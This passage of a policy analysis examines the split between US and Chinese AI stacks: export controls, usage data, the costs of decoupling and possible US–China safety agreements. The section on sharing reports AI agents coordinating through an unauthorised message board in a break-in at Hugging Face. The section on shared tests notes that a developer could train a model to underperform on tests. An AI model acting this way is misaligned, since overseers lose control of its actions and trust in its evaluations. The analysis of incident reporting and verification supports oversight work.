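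The group would start with strengths in lithography machines and other chipmaking tools, fast memory and wafers. Canada and Norway have large supplies of power. Europe and Japan have factories and hospitals that could become large customers. By pooling their orders, these countries could give a new supplier a market that none of them could provide alone.

The most obvious objection to a third stack is its cost. EuroStack, a 2025 proposal for European digital independence, called for €300 billion over ten years. Large American technology companies invested more than that in 2025 alone. The developers of a third stack could spend less than those companies by using open models and concentrating on running them. But they would then depend on American or Chinese research for the next generation of models, unless they paid for frontier training themselves.

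Chips are a harder problem than money. No company in Europe, Japan or South Korea sells AI processors on nearly Nvidia's scale. TSMC would probably have to manufacture a new design, and Taiwan, where it is based, depends on the United States for its security. Developers would also have to move their software from Nvidia's tools. If the group instead bought a million of Nvidia's B300s for about $40 billion, it would have a large supply of computing power in its own data centres but would still depend on an American supplier.

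The members would also have to agree on what to build and where, and each government would want the factories and jobs at home. Japan and South Korea signed the San Francisco Declaration and rely on US military protection, so they have more to lose than France from a quarrel with Washington. A government that feared the others would leave for a better American offer would hesitate to invest, just as suppliers hesitate to join an export control they expect others to break.

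A smaller project would avoid most of these difficulties. Middle powers could share data centres, pay for open models in their own languages and require public bodies to use software that runs on more than one company's chips. They could also negotiate using the chipmaking machines and memory they control. The United States needs the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to keep restricting sales to China, and in return they could ask it to guarantee that it will not cut off their supply of chips or models without notice. The guarantee would not be perfectly reliable, but it would cost much less than replacing Nvidia.

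## Whether restrictions speed up the split, and what the split costs

Middle powers want guarantees against being cut off because US controls have given them reason to fear it. Critics argue that this fear, together with China's response to being denied access, will make the controls self-defeating. Their argument has four steps.

1. A country that cannot buy a technology has a reason to build its own.
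2. Its substitutes become good enough for most uses.
3. Other countries that fear being cut off buy the substitutes.
4. The country that imposed the controls loses its customers, and with them its influence.

By late 2026 the argument fitted AI models much better than it fitted chips.

### China's pursuit of self-reliance

China wanted its own chip industry long before the US controls of October 2022. Its government set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and announced the Made in China 2025 industrial plan in 2015. In 2020 the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC. Chris McGuire, who worked on the 2022 controls in the Biden White House, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* that they extended the legal tool used against Huawei to cover all of China.

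The controls could still have sped up the effort, because Chinese companies had been less keen on it than their government. A cloud company that could buy Nvidia's chips had little reason to use worse local ones, but once it lost that choice, it became a customer for Huawei. An industry analyst quoted in the Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top five spots in global usage ranking* says restrictions accelerated Chinese companies' pursuit of self-reliance. Chinese state media have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but by early 2025 US policymakers had more or less accepted it. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes faster Chinese self-reliance as a downside that Washington had already taken into account. Washington's aim had become to make China do the work without foreign help and to confine its products to its home market.

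Removing the foreign help proved difficult. American toolmakers had to withdraw their engineers from China's advanced chip factories, but Japan and the Netherlands let their companies keep servicing machines already installed there. Those companies argued that if they left, Chinese engineers trained on the machines would take over the work. Rhodium Group cites a Financial Times report that SMIC had meanwhile raised the share of usable chips on its Ascend production line from 20 to 40 percent, doubling the number of usable chips per wafer.

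Relaxing the export controls did not weaken China's effort to build substitutes for American chips, which suggests that the controls were not the main reason for it. When Washington began approving sales of Nvidia's H200 in 2026, Beijing kept most of the chips out. Perhaps China would have sought self-reliance whatever the United States did. Or perhaps three years of controls had convinced Beijing that any foreign supply could stop again, in which case lifting the controls could not undo their effect. Either way, selling China more chips now would probably not stop it from making its own.

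### Whether the substitutes are good enough

Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI thinks the gap in compute between US and Chinese developers is unlikely to narrow much in the two or three years after April 2026, and is unsure about the period after that. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said that the gap between US and Chinese AI may be widening. McGuire adds that the leaders of Chinese AI companies all say they are short of compute.

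Some jobs need a better substitute than others. Huawei's chips are fairly good value for running finished models but much worse for training new ones, as DeepSeek found when it tried to train R2 on them. If Huawei had enough to sell, its chips could therefore satisfy a foreign ministry or bank some years before they satisfy a frontier lab.

Chinese models are already good enough for plenty of professional work. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, gives two examples from the legal industry. Thomson Reuters adapted Alibaba's Qwen for document reviews that it used to run on Claude. Harvey, a legal software company whose investors include OpenAI, built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K3 and reports that the model beat Fable 5 on complex legal tasks.

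### What a delay is worth

Even if China eventually makes excellent chips, the controls may have been worthwhile for the years before that. Suppose a rival would become self-sufficient after *T*<sub>0</sub> years without controls and after a shorter time, *T*<sub>1</sub>, with them. Holding the rival back is worth *b* a year to the controlling state until then. In return, the state gives up sales and influence worth *s* a year, which it would otherwise have kept for the full *T*<sub>0</sub> years. The controls pay off if

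*bT*<sub>1</sub> > *sT*<sub>0</sub>, or *b*/*s* > *T*<sub>0</sub>/*T*<sub>1</sub>

If controls bring self-sufficiency forward from year 12 to year 8, each year of delay must be worth at least 1.5 times what it costs for the controls to be worthwhile. Faster substitution makes controls more expensive, but they are self-defeating only if the delay is worth too little to justify the cost.

For now the cost in lost sales is probably low. McGuire points out that every US AI company is short of compute, so chips that Nvidia doesn't sell to China go to other buyers. Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled to $96 billion by August 2026, despite its shrinking share of the Chinese market. The cost would rise if the shortage ended.

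People disagree more about the benefit. Sebastian Mallaby, who supported the controls in 2022 but now has doubts, argues in the same podcast that a lead of three to six months matters little, because countries may differ by more than that in how fast they put AI to use. McGuire replies that a lead of 18 to 24 months would outweigh any such difference, and that the controls hurt China more as frontier models need more chips. Chinese models have trailed by seven or eight months on most broad measures, so the controls have not yet produced a lead that long. But the lead might be shorter without them, and a few months could matter a lot if AI starts improving very quickly. The formula also weights every year equally, whereas someone who expects a breakthrough by 2030 would care far more about the next four years than about lost sales in the late 2030s.

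### Predictions about middle-tier countries

In early 2025, critics of the AI Diffusion Rule predicted that its caps would drive middle-tier countries away. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicted that these countries would try to join the top tier, and argued that the bigger risk was that some would build their own mid-range AI stack. It added that the rule's exemption for open weights would encourage middle-tier countries to rely on open models, where China was strongest. In April, a commentary in Project Syndicate warned that Central and Eastern Europeans might look to China.

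Another reason CSIS expected resentment was that the caps would tighten automatically as chips became more powerful. A country's allowance of about 50,000 H100s was equivalent to about 13,200 of Nvidia's GB300s, and CSIS estimated that it would equal about 6,400 of the chips on sale in 2027.

Washington abandoned the rule before any cap took effect, so the predictions were never properly tested. Later events are evidence only of how countries respond to the threat of caps and to other US pressure. Few countries moved towards China on chips. The Gulf states accepted American conditions to get Nvidia's hardware, the EU signed the Pax Silica Declaration, and Malaysia withdrew its announcement about Huawei. These governments still wanted the best chips, and Huawei had hardly any to offer them.

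There was a larger shift toward Chinese models, but DeepSeek released R1 a week after the rule came out, so their effects are hard to separate. The Conversable Economist (2026) summarises a study by the research organisation RAND, which tracked visits from 135 countries to seven American and thirteen Chinese AI websites between April 2024 and May 2025. According to RAND figures cited in *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an online study of AI usage data, the Chinese share of the global market rose from 3 to 13 percent within two months of R1's release. People choosing a chatbot have little reason to think about chip quotas, so R1 is the more likely cause. Comparing countries would be a better check. If the rule mattered, Chinese services should have gained more in Poland, which faced a cap, than in Germany, which did not. That comparison would still miss organisations that downloaded a model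 and ran it themselves.

### The June 2026 suspension and US firms

The best-known evidence for the self-defeat argument comes from the 18 days in June 2026 when a US order kept Anthropic's Fable 5 offline. At the time, Gordon's *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (2026) suggested that the order might give Chinese models a big boost. AI Central's *Tug-of-War* later argued that the effect on the market had lasted after the order ended. As evidence, it cited Chinese models' share of US firms' usage, which rose from about 11 percent to over 30 percent and peaked at 46 percent.

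Those figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access hundreds of models, and they mostly cover the months before the order. According to Quartz (2026), the share had been above 30 percent in every week since 8 February. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reports that US firms on OpenRouter first used Chinese models more than American ones in March. The rise began earlier among OpenRouter's users worldwide. *State of AI*, a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), found that Chinese open models' share of weekly tokens rose from 1.2 percent in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025.

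*Quantitative Analysis* looks more closely at June and concludes that Zhipu took most of the share that Anthropic lost, but adding up its figures for all five Chinese developers gives a different result.

| Share of OpenRouter's prompt tokens | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Zhipu | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
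| All five Chinese developers | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

The combined Chinese share fell slightly over the month, so Zhipu seems to have gained mainly from other Chinese developers. Anthropic's share also fell, but the site was growing so fast that Anthropic's traffic rose from about 4.6 trillion tokens in the first week of June to 5.6 trillion in the last. Its traffic was down only in comparison with the week of Fable 5's launch. The data are imperfect. For example, the weekly figures show no traffic for Zhipu in early June, while the daily figures show about 63 billion tokens a day, or nearly 2 percent of the site's traffic.

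The timing also points to Zhipu's new model as the cause of its growth. The order reached Anthropic on the evening of Friday 12 June, and Zhipu announced GLM-5.2 on Tuesday 16 June. On the three days in between, Zhipu's older model handled 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens, all below its usual level. Zhipu's traffic rose sharply only on the Tuesday. The order did not affect Anthropic's other models, according to the company's statement, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, so customers who lost Fable 5 had no urgent need for a Chinese replacement.

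The Chinese share among US firms did rise soon afterwards. Wallstreetcn puts it at 63 percent in the first week of July and about 58 percent later, well above the earlier peak of 46 percent. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, so customers were no longer switching because they couldn't get it. They may have feared another suspension, but they also had GLM-5.2 to try, and Fable 5 came back with new usage limits and a switch to credit-based billing, which annoyed many developers.

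### Price and the limits of OpenRouter's data

Chinese models are much cheaper, and that would explain a long rise better than a short suspension would. An OpenRouter analyst told CNBC that the open Chinese models cost 60 to 90 percent less than the top American ones. In July, a million tokens of output cost $0.87 from DeepSeek V4 Pro, $4.40 from GLM-5.2, $15 from Kimi K3 and $50 from Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). The AI start-up Lindy moved all its Claude traffic to DeepSeek in June. AI Central treats the move as a response to the order, but Lindy's chief executive talked about the savings.

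A cheaper model can save less than its price per token implies, because it may use more tokens. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 used 16,000. If a model needs 2.6 times as many tokens, a 60 percent discount per token saves nothing, though a 90 percent discount still cuts the bill by about three quarters.

Aubakirova and colleagues found that, across the models on OpenRouter, a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. This weak link doesn't rule out price as the explanation, because better models usually cost more and also attract more users. The relevant comparison for a switch from Claude to DeepSeek is the difference in price between two models that can both do the job.

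OpenRouter's data also represent the whole market poorly. Its customers have chosen a service designed for switching between models, while many large companies buy directly from a developer or run models on their own machines. Epoch AI notes that most people who use Claude probably don't reach it through OpenRouter. Token counts also overstate the commercial importance of cheap models. Anthropic had about 12 percent of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending, according to an August article in Fortune (2026).

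Two other datasets show the same contrast between volume and spending. Vercel, a US company, routes requests from its customers' applications to many AI developers. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) counts the traffic of four Chinese labs that serve their own open models. Their share of tokens rose from 11 percent in April to 29 percent in June, but they received less than 4 percent of spending. Most of the growth came from DeepSeek, which had released V4 Pro in April. Vercel reports that the four labs' share passed a third in July, after Fable 5 had returned.

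The payments company Ramp can see what its American business customers pay for. Its *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) reports that 5.8 percent of those that spent money on AI in June used platforms offering open and Chinese models, up from 4.5 percent in January. Of the businesses using these platforms, 96.4 percent also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, so they seem to be adding Chinese models to what they already use. Their median spending on AI was $248 per employee, about 23 times as much as the typical firm's. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that Anthropic gained customers during the suspension and that 43.5 percent of businesses paid for its products in July.

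American developers can also respond by cutting prices. Fortune (2026) reports that by September OpenAI had cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 percent, making it cheaper than some Chinese open models. Chinese models still kept their lead on OpenRouter. In the week to 22 November they processed at least 53 percent of its tokens, based on figures in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). It was their 30th week in the lead, so the run began around the start of May, six weeks before the order.

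### A fair test of causation

To measure how the suspension affected the use of Chinese models, a researcher would need records for individual customers, which OpenRouter and Vercel have. The researcher could compare customers who had started using Fable 5 with similar customers who had not. Suppose Chinese models' share of usage rose from 30 to 40 percent in the first group and from 30 to 38 percent in the second. The suspension would then account for about 2 of the 10 points, assuming the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

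That would measure the effect of losing access. Fear of future orders needs a different test because it could affect every customer. A firm that only wants to save money should be as happy with a cheap American model as with a cheap Chinese one, while a firm that fears US orders should prefer weights it can download and keep, or a supplier outside US control. The researcher could also compare American firms with foreign ones, because the order singled out foreigners. Most published figures concern US firms, which have the least reason to fear such an order. The figures are therefore weak evidence of whether other countries are turning to China to protect themselves from US orders.

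The study would also have to account for the release of GLM-5.2, perhaps by looking at how quickly customers adopted other strong Chinese models in quieter months. It would need to track spending as well as tokens for several months after 1 July.

Without such a study, it seems most likely that price and better models drove the long rise, and that the suspension added a little to it. The order may have affected companies' planning more. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, called it a "regulatory kill-switch" and advised companies to consider export controls when they buy AI. American companies now have their own reasons to defend Chinese models. In July, 179 start-ups signed a letter urging the White House to preserve access to Chinese open weights, according to AI Central.

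### Economic estimates of decoupling

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Trade Organization (WTO) have estimated what a wider technological split would cost. *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling* (Cerdeiro et al., 2021), an IMF working paper, puts the loss at around 5 percent of GDP for many countries. *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation* (Góes and Bekkers, 2022), a WTO paper, finds losses of up to 12 percent in some regions, with poorer regions losing most. The IMF's *Geoeconomic Fragmentation and the Future of Multilateralism* (2023) estimates that a split in trade alone would cost 0.2 to 7 percent of world output, and that with technological decoupling added, the loss would be 8 to 12 percent in some countries.

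Economists produce such figures with models of the world economy, starting from data on what each country's industries buy from every other country. They assign countries to blocs, make trade between the blocs expensive or impossible, and calculate how prices, production and incomes adjust. The loss is the difference in income between the divided world and an undivided one.

A simplified version shows why the estimates vary so much. Let *m* be the share of a country's spending that goes to suppliers in the other bloc. Let *ε* measure how easily buyers can switch, as the percentage by which purchases from a supplier fall, relative to purchases from others, when its relative price rises by 1 percent. If trade with the other bloc stops and other suppliers' prices stay the same, the share of real income lost is

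1 − (1 − *m*)<sup>1/*ε*</sup>

| Share bought from the other bloc | Switching is hard (*ε* = 1) | Moderate (*ε* = 4) | Easy (*ε* = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 20% | 5.4% | 2.8% |

For the same amount of trade, the loss is about eight times as large when switching suppliers is hard as when it is easy. Switching is usually harder in the first few years, before companies have built new factories and found new suppliers, so short-run losses can be much larger than long-run ones. Estimates also depend heavily on where the line between the blocs is drawn, because a country that has to choose a bloc loses more than one that can go on trading with both.

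Models that include the spread of ideas usually give larger losses, because countries learn from the technology they import. If a split slowed a country's productivity growth from 2.0 to 1.8 percent a year, its income after 20 years would be about 4 percent lower than without the split, on top of any loss from reduced trade. Poorer countries depend more on ideas from abroad, which is why they lose most in the WTO paper.

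These estimates are at best a rough guide to the cost of a split in AI, because they predate most of the AI boom and cover far more than AI. If AI raises productivity greatly, losing access to it would cost more than they imply. On the other hand, ideas still pass from one bloc to the other through open-weight models, even when chips cannot.

Some of the cost of duplication shows up in chip prices. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, an Nvidia chip does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as a Huawei chip. A Chinese lab that spends $1 billion on Huawei chips therefore gets as much arithmetic as a lab elsewhere gets from about $290 million of Nvidia chips. Chinese developers and taxpayers now bear most of that cost. Countries in neither bloc would begin to pay it too if they had to buy a second set of hardware to stay on good terms with both.

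### Sharing, racing and dependence on one supplier

A split could make it harder for developers to learn from one another's accidents. After the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed what OpenAI's agents had done. Nolan reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and that roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. A developer in Beijing can read those findings and check whether its own agents behave similarly. If companies treated such reports as sensitive technology and shared them only within their own bloc, developers elsewhere might repeat accidents that had already been investigated.

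Openness has so far limited this problem. British and American government testers could examine Kimi K3 closely because Moonshot published its weights. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights and refused foreign customers, each side would know much less about the other's best models.

Hostility between the blocs could also make a race more dangerous, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But in the same model a leader with a longer lead can be more cautious, so controls that slow Chinese labs could make American ones safer. In practice, though, a US lab's closest competitor is usually another US lab, and holding China back by an extra six months does not give Anthropic any more time relative to OpenAI.

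Two blocs that each build their own chips and train their own frontier models spend more to reach the same point, which may slow both down. Duplicated safety research is less wasteful, because a second team may notice a danger that the first missed.

The strongest safety argument for having two stacks is that customers depend less on any one supplier. If two services each have a 1 percent chance of being down on a given day and fail independently, the chance that both are down is 0.01 percent. A hospital that had used Fable 5 with DeepSeek V4 Pro as a backup could have kept working through the suspension. Aubakirova and colleagues also see the variety of models in use as protection against dependence on one stack.

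But this benefit depends on having a choice of suppliers, and a complete split would remove some of that choice. If the hospital's government allowed only American technology, the hospital would lose its Chinese backup. It could use two American models instead, but one order from Washington could cut off access to both.

Separate development could also mean fewer shared flaws. A lab that trains its model on Claude's answers may copy Claude's blind spots, and an attack that works on one model may then work on the other. Companies that build on the same open model can also inherit its flaws. Harvey's legal model, which is built on Kimi K3, may have inherited any hidden weakness in it. Labs that cannot distil or download each other's models have to solve more problems independently, so their systems would probably fail in different ways.

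### A second source of dangerous capabilities

Division affects how long defenders have to prepare. Suppose American developers keep a dangerous capability away from the public for *H* months, a Chinese lab matches it after *L* months, and that lab waits another *r* months before it publishes the weights. Defenders then have

the smaller of *H* and *L* + *r*

If *H* is 12 months, *L* is 7 months and *r* is half a month, as it was for GLM-5.3, defenders have seven and a half months. Chip controls that raised *L* to 10 months would give them three more. A split into rival blocs can hardly shorten the wait *r*, which is already only two weeks. To that extent, chip controls slow the spread of dangerous capabilities.

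Division can make Chinese labs less likely to wait longer before publishing. If they waited four months, defenders would have 11 months, slightly more than the chip controls would give them. Labs with commercial ties to the United States might have more reason to agree to that. In August 2026 Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which would host Kimi K3 and pay Moonshot up to 30 percent of the revenue from the model. A cloud company negotiating such a deal can ask for safety tests or a delay as part of it, but has nothing to offer a lab that has no American customers and uses only Chinese chips.

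A shortage of chips may also encourage labs to release their models openly. A lab without enough hardware to serve foreign customers can still win them by publishing its weights and letting other companies run the model. If that is an important motive, the controls slow each new Chinese model but make it more likely that anyone can download it. Chinese labs have other reasons to publish, such as attracting developers, so it is hard to tell how much the shortage contributes.

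A second source of chips would be more serious than a second source of models. A government that Washington denies chips today can download a finished Chinese model, but it cannot easily get the hardware to train its own frontier model. If Huawei began to export large numbers of training chips, that government could buy them, and US controls would no longer limit who can train frontier models. Memory shortages make exports on that scale unlikely before the end of the decade.

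## Agreements between rival blocs

The United States and China compete over chips and customers but still share a few interests. Neither gains if one mistakes the other's accident for an attack, or if terrorists get a model that can design viruses. In 2026 the two governments began an AI dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but by early December they had not published a signed agreement on AI.

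### Six possible agreements

An agreement needs little trust if it reveals few secrets and cheating would be discovered quickly. The table lists agreements by how much trust they need, in our judgement, starting with the least.

| Agreement | What it reveals | How cheating would show | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis line | Only what the caller chooses to tell | Nobody answers | US–Soviet hotline of 1963 |
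| Common technical standards | Little, since specifications are public | A product fails a test | 5G |
| Notice of serious incidents | Weak points in a lab's models and security | Victims, researchers or spies find an unreported incident | 1986 convention on nuclear accidents |
| Shared tests for dangerous capabilities | What a model can do and what testers fear | A fresh test gives a different result | Joint tests by US, British and allied institutes, without China |
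| Joint action to keep capabilities from non-state groups | Police and intelligence information | A dangerous model appears online, or suspects go free | UN Security Council Resolution 1540 |
| Verified limits on training | Where chips are and how their owners use them | Inspectors find chips missing or an undeclared data centre | Nuclear inspections; nothing yet for AI |

A crisis line is useful even between governments that may lie. Suppose AI agents from one country break into a bank in another, whose government sees a 30 percent chance that the attack was deliberate. Suppose also that a government would call to explain an accident 90 percent of the time, and would call with a false story after a deliberate attack 30 percent of the time. A call would then lower the second government's estimate to 12.5 percent, and silence would raise it to 75 percent. The line only helps if the other side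 answers, and in February 2023 China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary after US forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

Common standards give companies on both sides a larger market, and American and Chinese experts already work together on the AI committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. The two sides need little trust in each other, because any buyer can test a product against a published specification. However, a standard for data formats or incident reports does not stop anyone from building a dangerous model.

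An agreement on AI incidents would require each government to disclose an incident before the other side discovered it. Each side would learn about failures that its own labs might repeat, and might get a warning before runaway agents reached its networks. In 1986 the Soviet Union did not disclose the Chernobyl accident until Swedish monitors detected radiation, and governments adopted a convention on early notification five months later. An AI accident may leave no trace outside the lab, so a government could hide one for longer. The two sides would also need to agree on which events to report, such as a model breaking into outside computers or a thief taking a frontier model's weights.

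American and Chinese testers can share their methods, exchange their results, or let each other examine unreleased models. Each option reveals more than the one before. Even methods can be sensitive, since a reader could learn what to look up from a good set of questions about making a virus more dangerous. Both sides would gain a common measure of danger, but China would gain more from an exchange of access, because American testers can already download models such as Kimi K3. A developer could cheat by training its model to do badly on the test. Testers who have the weights can try to undo that training, but testers who can only use the model through an account have much less chance of noticing it.

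Resolution 1540, which the Security Council adopted in 2004, obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. A similar agreement on AI could commit governments to screen orders for synthetic DNA, warn each other about suspicious customers and delay the open release of dangerous models. Both blocs would be safer from terrorists. It would be obvious if a model were published in breach of the agreement, but lax enforcement would be harder to detect. The United States and China already cooperate against illegal drugs. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports joint cases involving new drugs and the chemicals used to make them, with dozens of suspects caught in the two countries. Agreement on AI would be harder, because delaying open releases would mostly restrict Chinese labs, and Beijing would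 expect something in return.

Verified limits on training would let each side stop racing without fearing that the other had carried on. Both governments could, for example, ban training runs above 10<sup>27</sup> operations. An H100 chip working at 40 percent of its top speed performs about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in 90 days, so a 90-day run of that size would need about 325,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw about 450 megawatts. A Chinese project on that scale would be hard to hide because it would use computing power equal to more than a third of Huawei's expected output for 2026.

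Each year the limit would become harder to check. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every nine months, as they once did in image recognition, then after two years the same capability would take only about 51,000 H100s and 70 megawatts. The governments would have to keep lowering the limit and inspecting smaller sites. Smuggled chips would make checking even harder, because no official record shows where they are. Inspectors would also learn the location and workload of each side's most valuable data centres, which neither army would want the other to know.

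### What the two governments announced in 2026

The dialogue goes back to President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted soon afterwards that China had given no date for the talks and that Washington had issued no similar statement. By August the talks were planned to cover managing the risks of frontier models and keeping the models from non-state groups, according to AI Central.

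The first talks took place in New York in late September, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. President Trump was less willing to cooperate in public. That same week he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and before meeting Xi Jinping he posted "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Justice Department).

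The US and Chinese governments each published a list of what Xi's visit to Washington had achieved, and the lists nearly match on AI. Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a channel for incidents. Only the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses the term "super intelligence". The Greek technology site InfoCom points out that the White House did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

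The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent, in a speech on 10 November, expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi held their next summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. This Chinese account does not mention the dialogue, the channel or any exchange about testing.

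The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump told reporters the same day that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

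| Subject | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | In the September fact sheet | Announced in May and listed in September |
| Incident channel | In the September fact sheet | Listed in September |
| Exchange of testing practices | Expected, in Bessent's speech | Not in its account of Shenzhen |
| Humans in military decisions | Announced in a television interview | Only human control of AI in general |
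| "Joint guardrails" | Announced at a press briefing | Not in its account of Shenzhen |

The incident channel is the most solid of these results because both governments announced it in writing, in almost the same words. The military understanding is much weaker. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement after the talks included it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

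The new understanding has a precedent in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers far more operations, which makes it vaguer. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm every strike. Under the first reading, an army could let AI choose hundreds of targets and still comply. In September the two militaries promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, which would be a sensible place to settle the question.

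### The UN bodies and the Manchester Compact

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, neither of which can make rules or inspect labs. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and summarise the evidence on risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and researchers together to discuss policy. The founding resolution scheduled the Dialogue's meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

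The panel could still help rivals agree. American and Chinese officials who distrust each other's claims about a danger may accept the same finding from an international group of scientists. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, told the Security Council on 23 September that AI should remain demonstrably under human control, and Xi used similar language at the White House the next day. Such wording is easy to accept because it doesn't commit anyone to a test or an inspection.

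At the same session, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that countries start with small promises they could all make, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would next build ways to check one another's commitments, and then a global alert system. OpenAI's Sam Altman also asked for fast, shared incident reports. Roytburg notes that a few rich companies can most easily afford the heavy testing that Anthropic and OpenAI favour.

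Britain wants to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to make more progress. The UK Prime Minister's Office proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November 2026 in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes leaders will agree on it at their summit in Manchester in November 2027. The Greek site Enikos, citing Politico, reports that few people know what form the compact will take, and that Burnham will probably start with private talks when Britain takes over the presidency in December.

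Nobody has signed the compact, and Britain would need American and Chinese support for it to cover the leading labs. Britain has contacts on both sides. It belongs to Pax Silica, and British and Chinese officials agreed in Beijing in May to cooperate more closely on AI governance, according to MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026). Incident reports are probably the most promising part of the compact, since Washington and Beijing have already accepted the idea between themselves, while independent checks would be a much bigger step for them.

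### The comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty

People who want a treaty on AI often point to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. It let the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them, but they promised not to pass them on and to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members agreed not to have nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology.

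The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there could be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, and today there are nine. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Inspections have sometimes failed. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until its defeat in 1991, after which the IAEA sought wider powers to look for undeclared sites.

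The inspectors work much like auditors. For each site they calculate

missing material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The same calculation works for AI chips. A country that had 100,000 chips, imported 40,000 and scrapped 5,000 should have 135,000. If inspectors count only 130,000, 5,000 are missing. The IAEA compares missing uranium with the amount needed for a bomb, and inspectors could compare missing chips with the number needed for a large training run. On the figures above, 5,000 H100s would take about 16 years to perform 10<sup>27</sup> operations, which is too slow to train a secret frontier model. But they could run about 78 copies of Kimi K3 at 64 chips each.

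This kind of accounting suits the chip industry because so few companies make advanced chips that inspectors could compare what a country declares with what the makers shipped. Many countries also want chips badly enough to accept conditions. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted US security conditions for Nvidia chips, having agreed in 2009 to give up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel in return for nuclear cooperation with the United States.

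A government that gives up its own AI project in return for American technology needs a dependable supplier. On 20 November 2026 Trump said that the United States would not allow its companies to build data centres abroad, according to WGCU. Three days later the Commerce Department announced the agreement with Qatar, under which American companies will run data centres there. A government considering such a bargain would need to know which statement reflects American policy.

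The comparison fails for model weights because copying a model, unlike handing over plutonium, leaves the original in place, so the audit cannot show that a copy was made. Inspectors can seal a known data centre, but they cannot prove that nobody has stored the file elsewhere.

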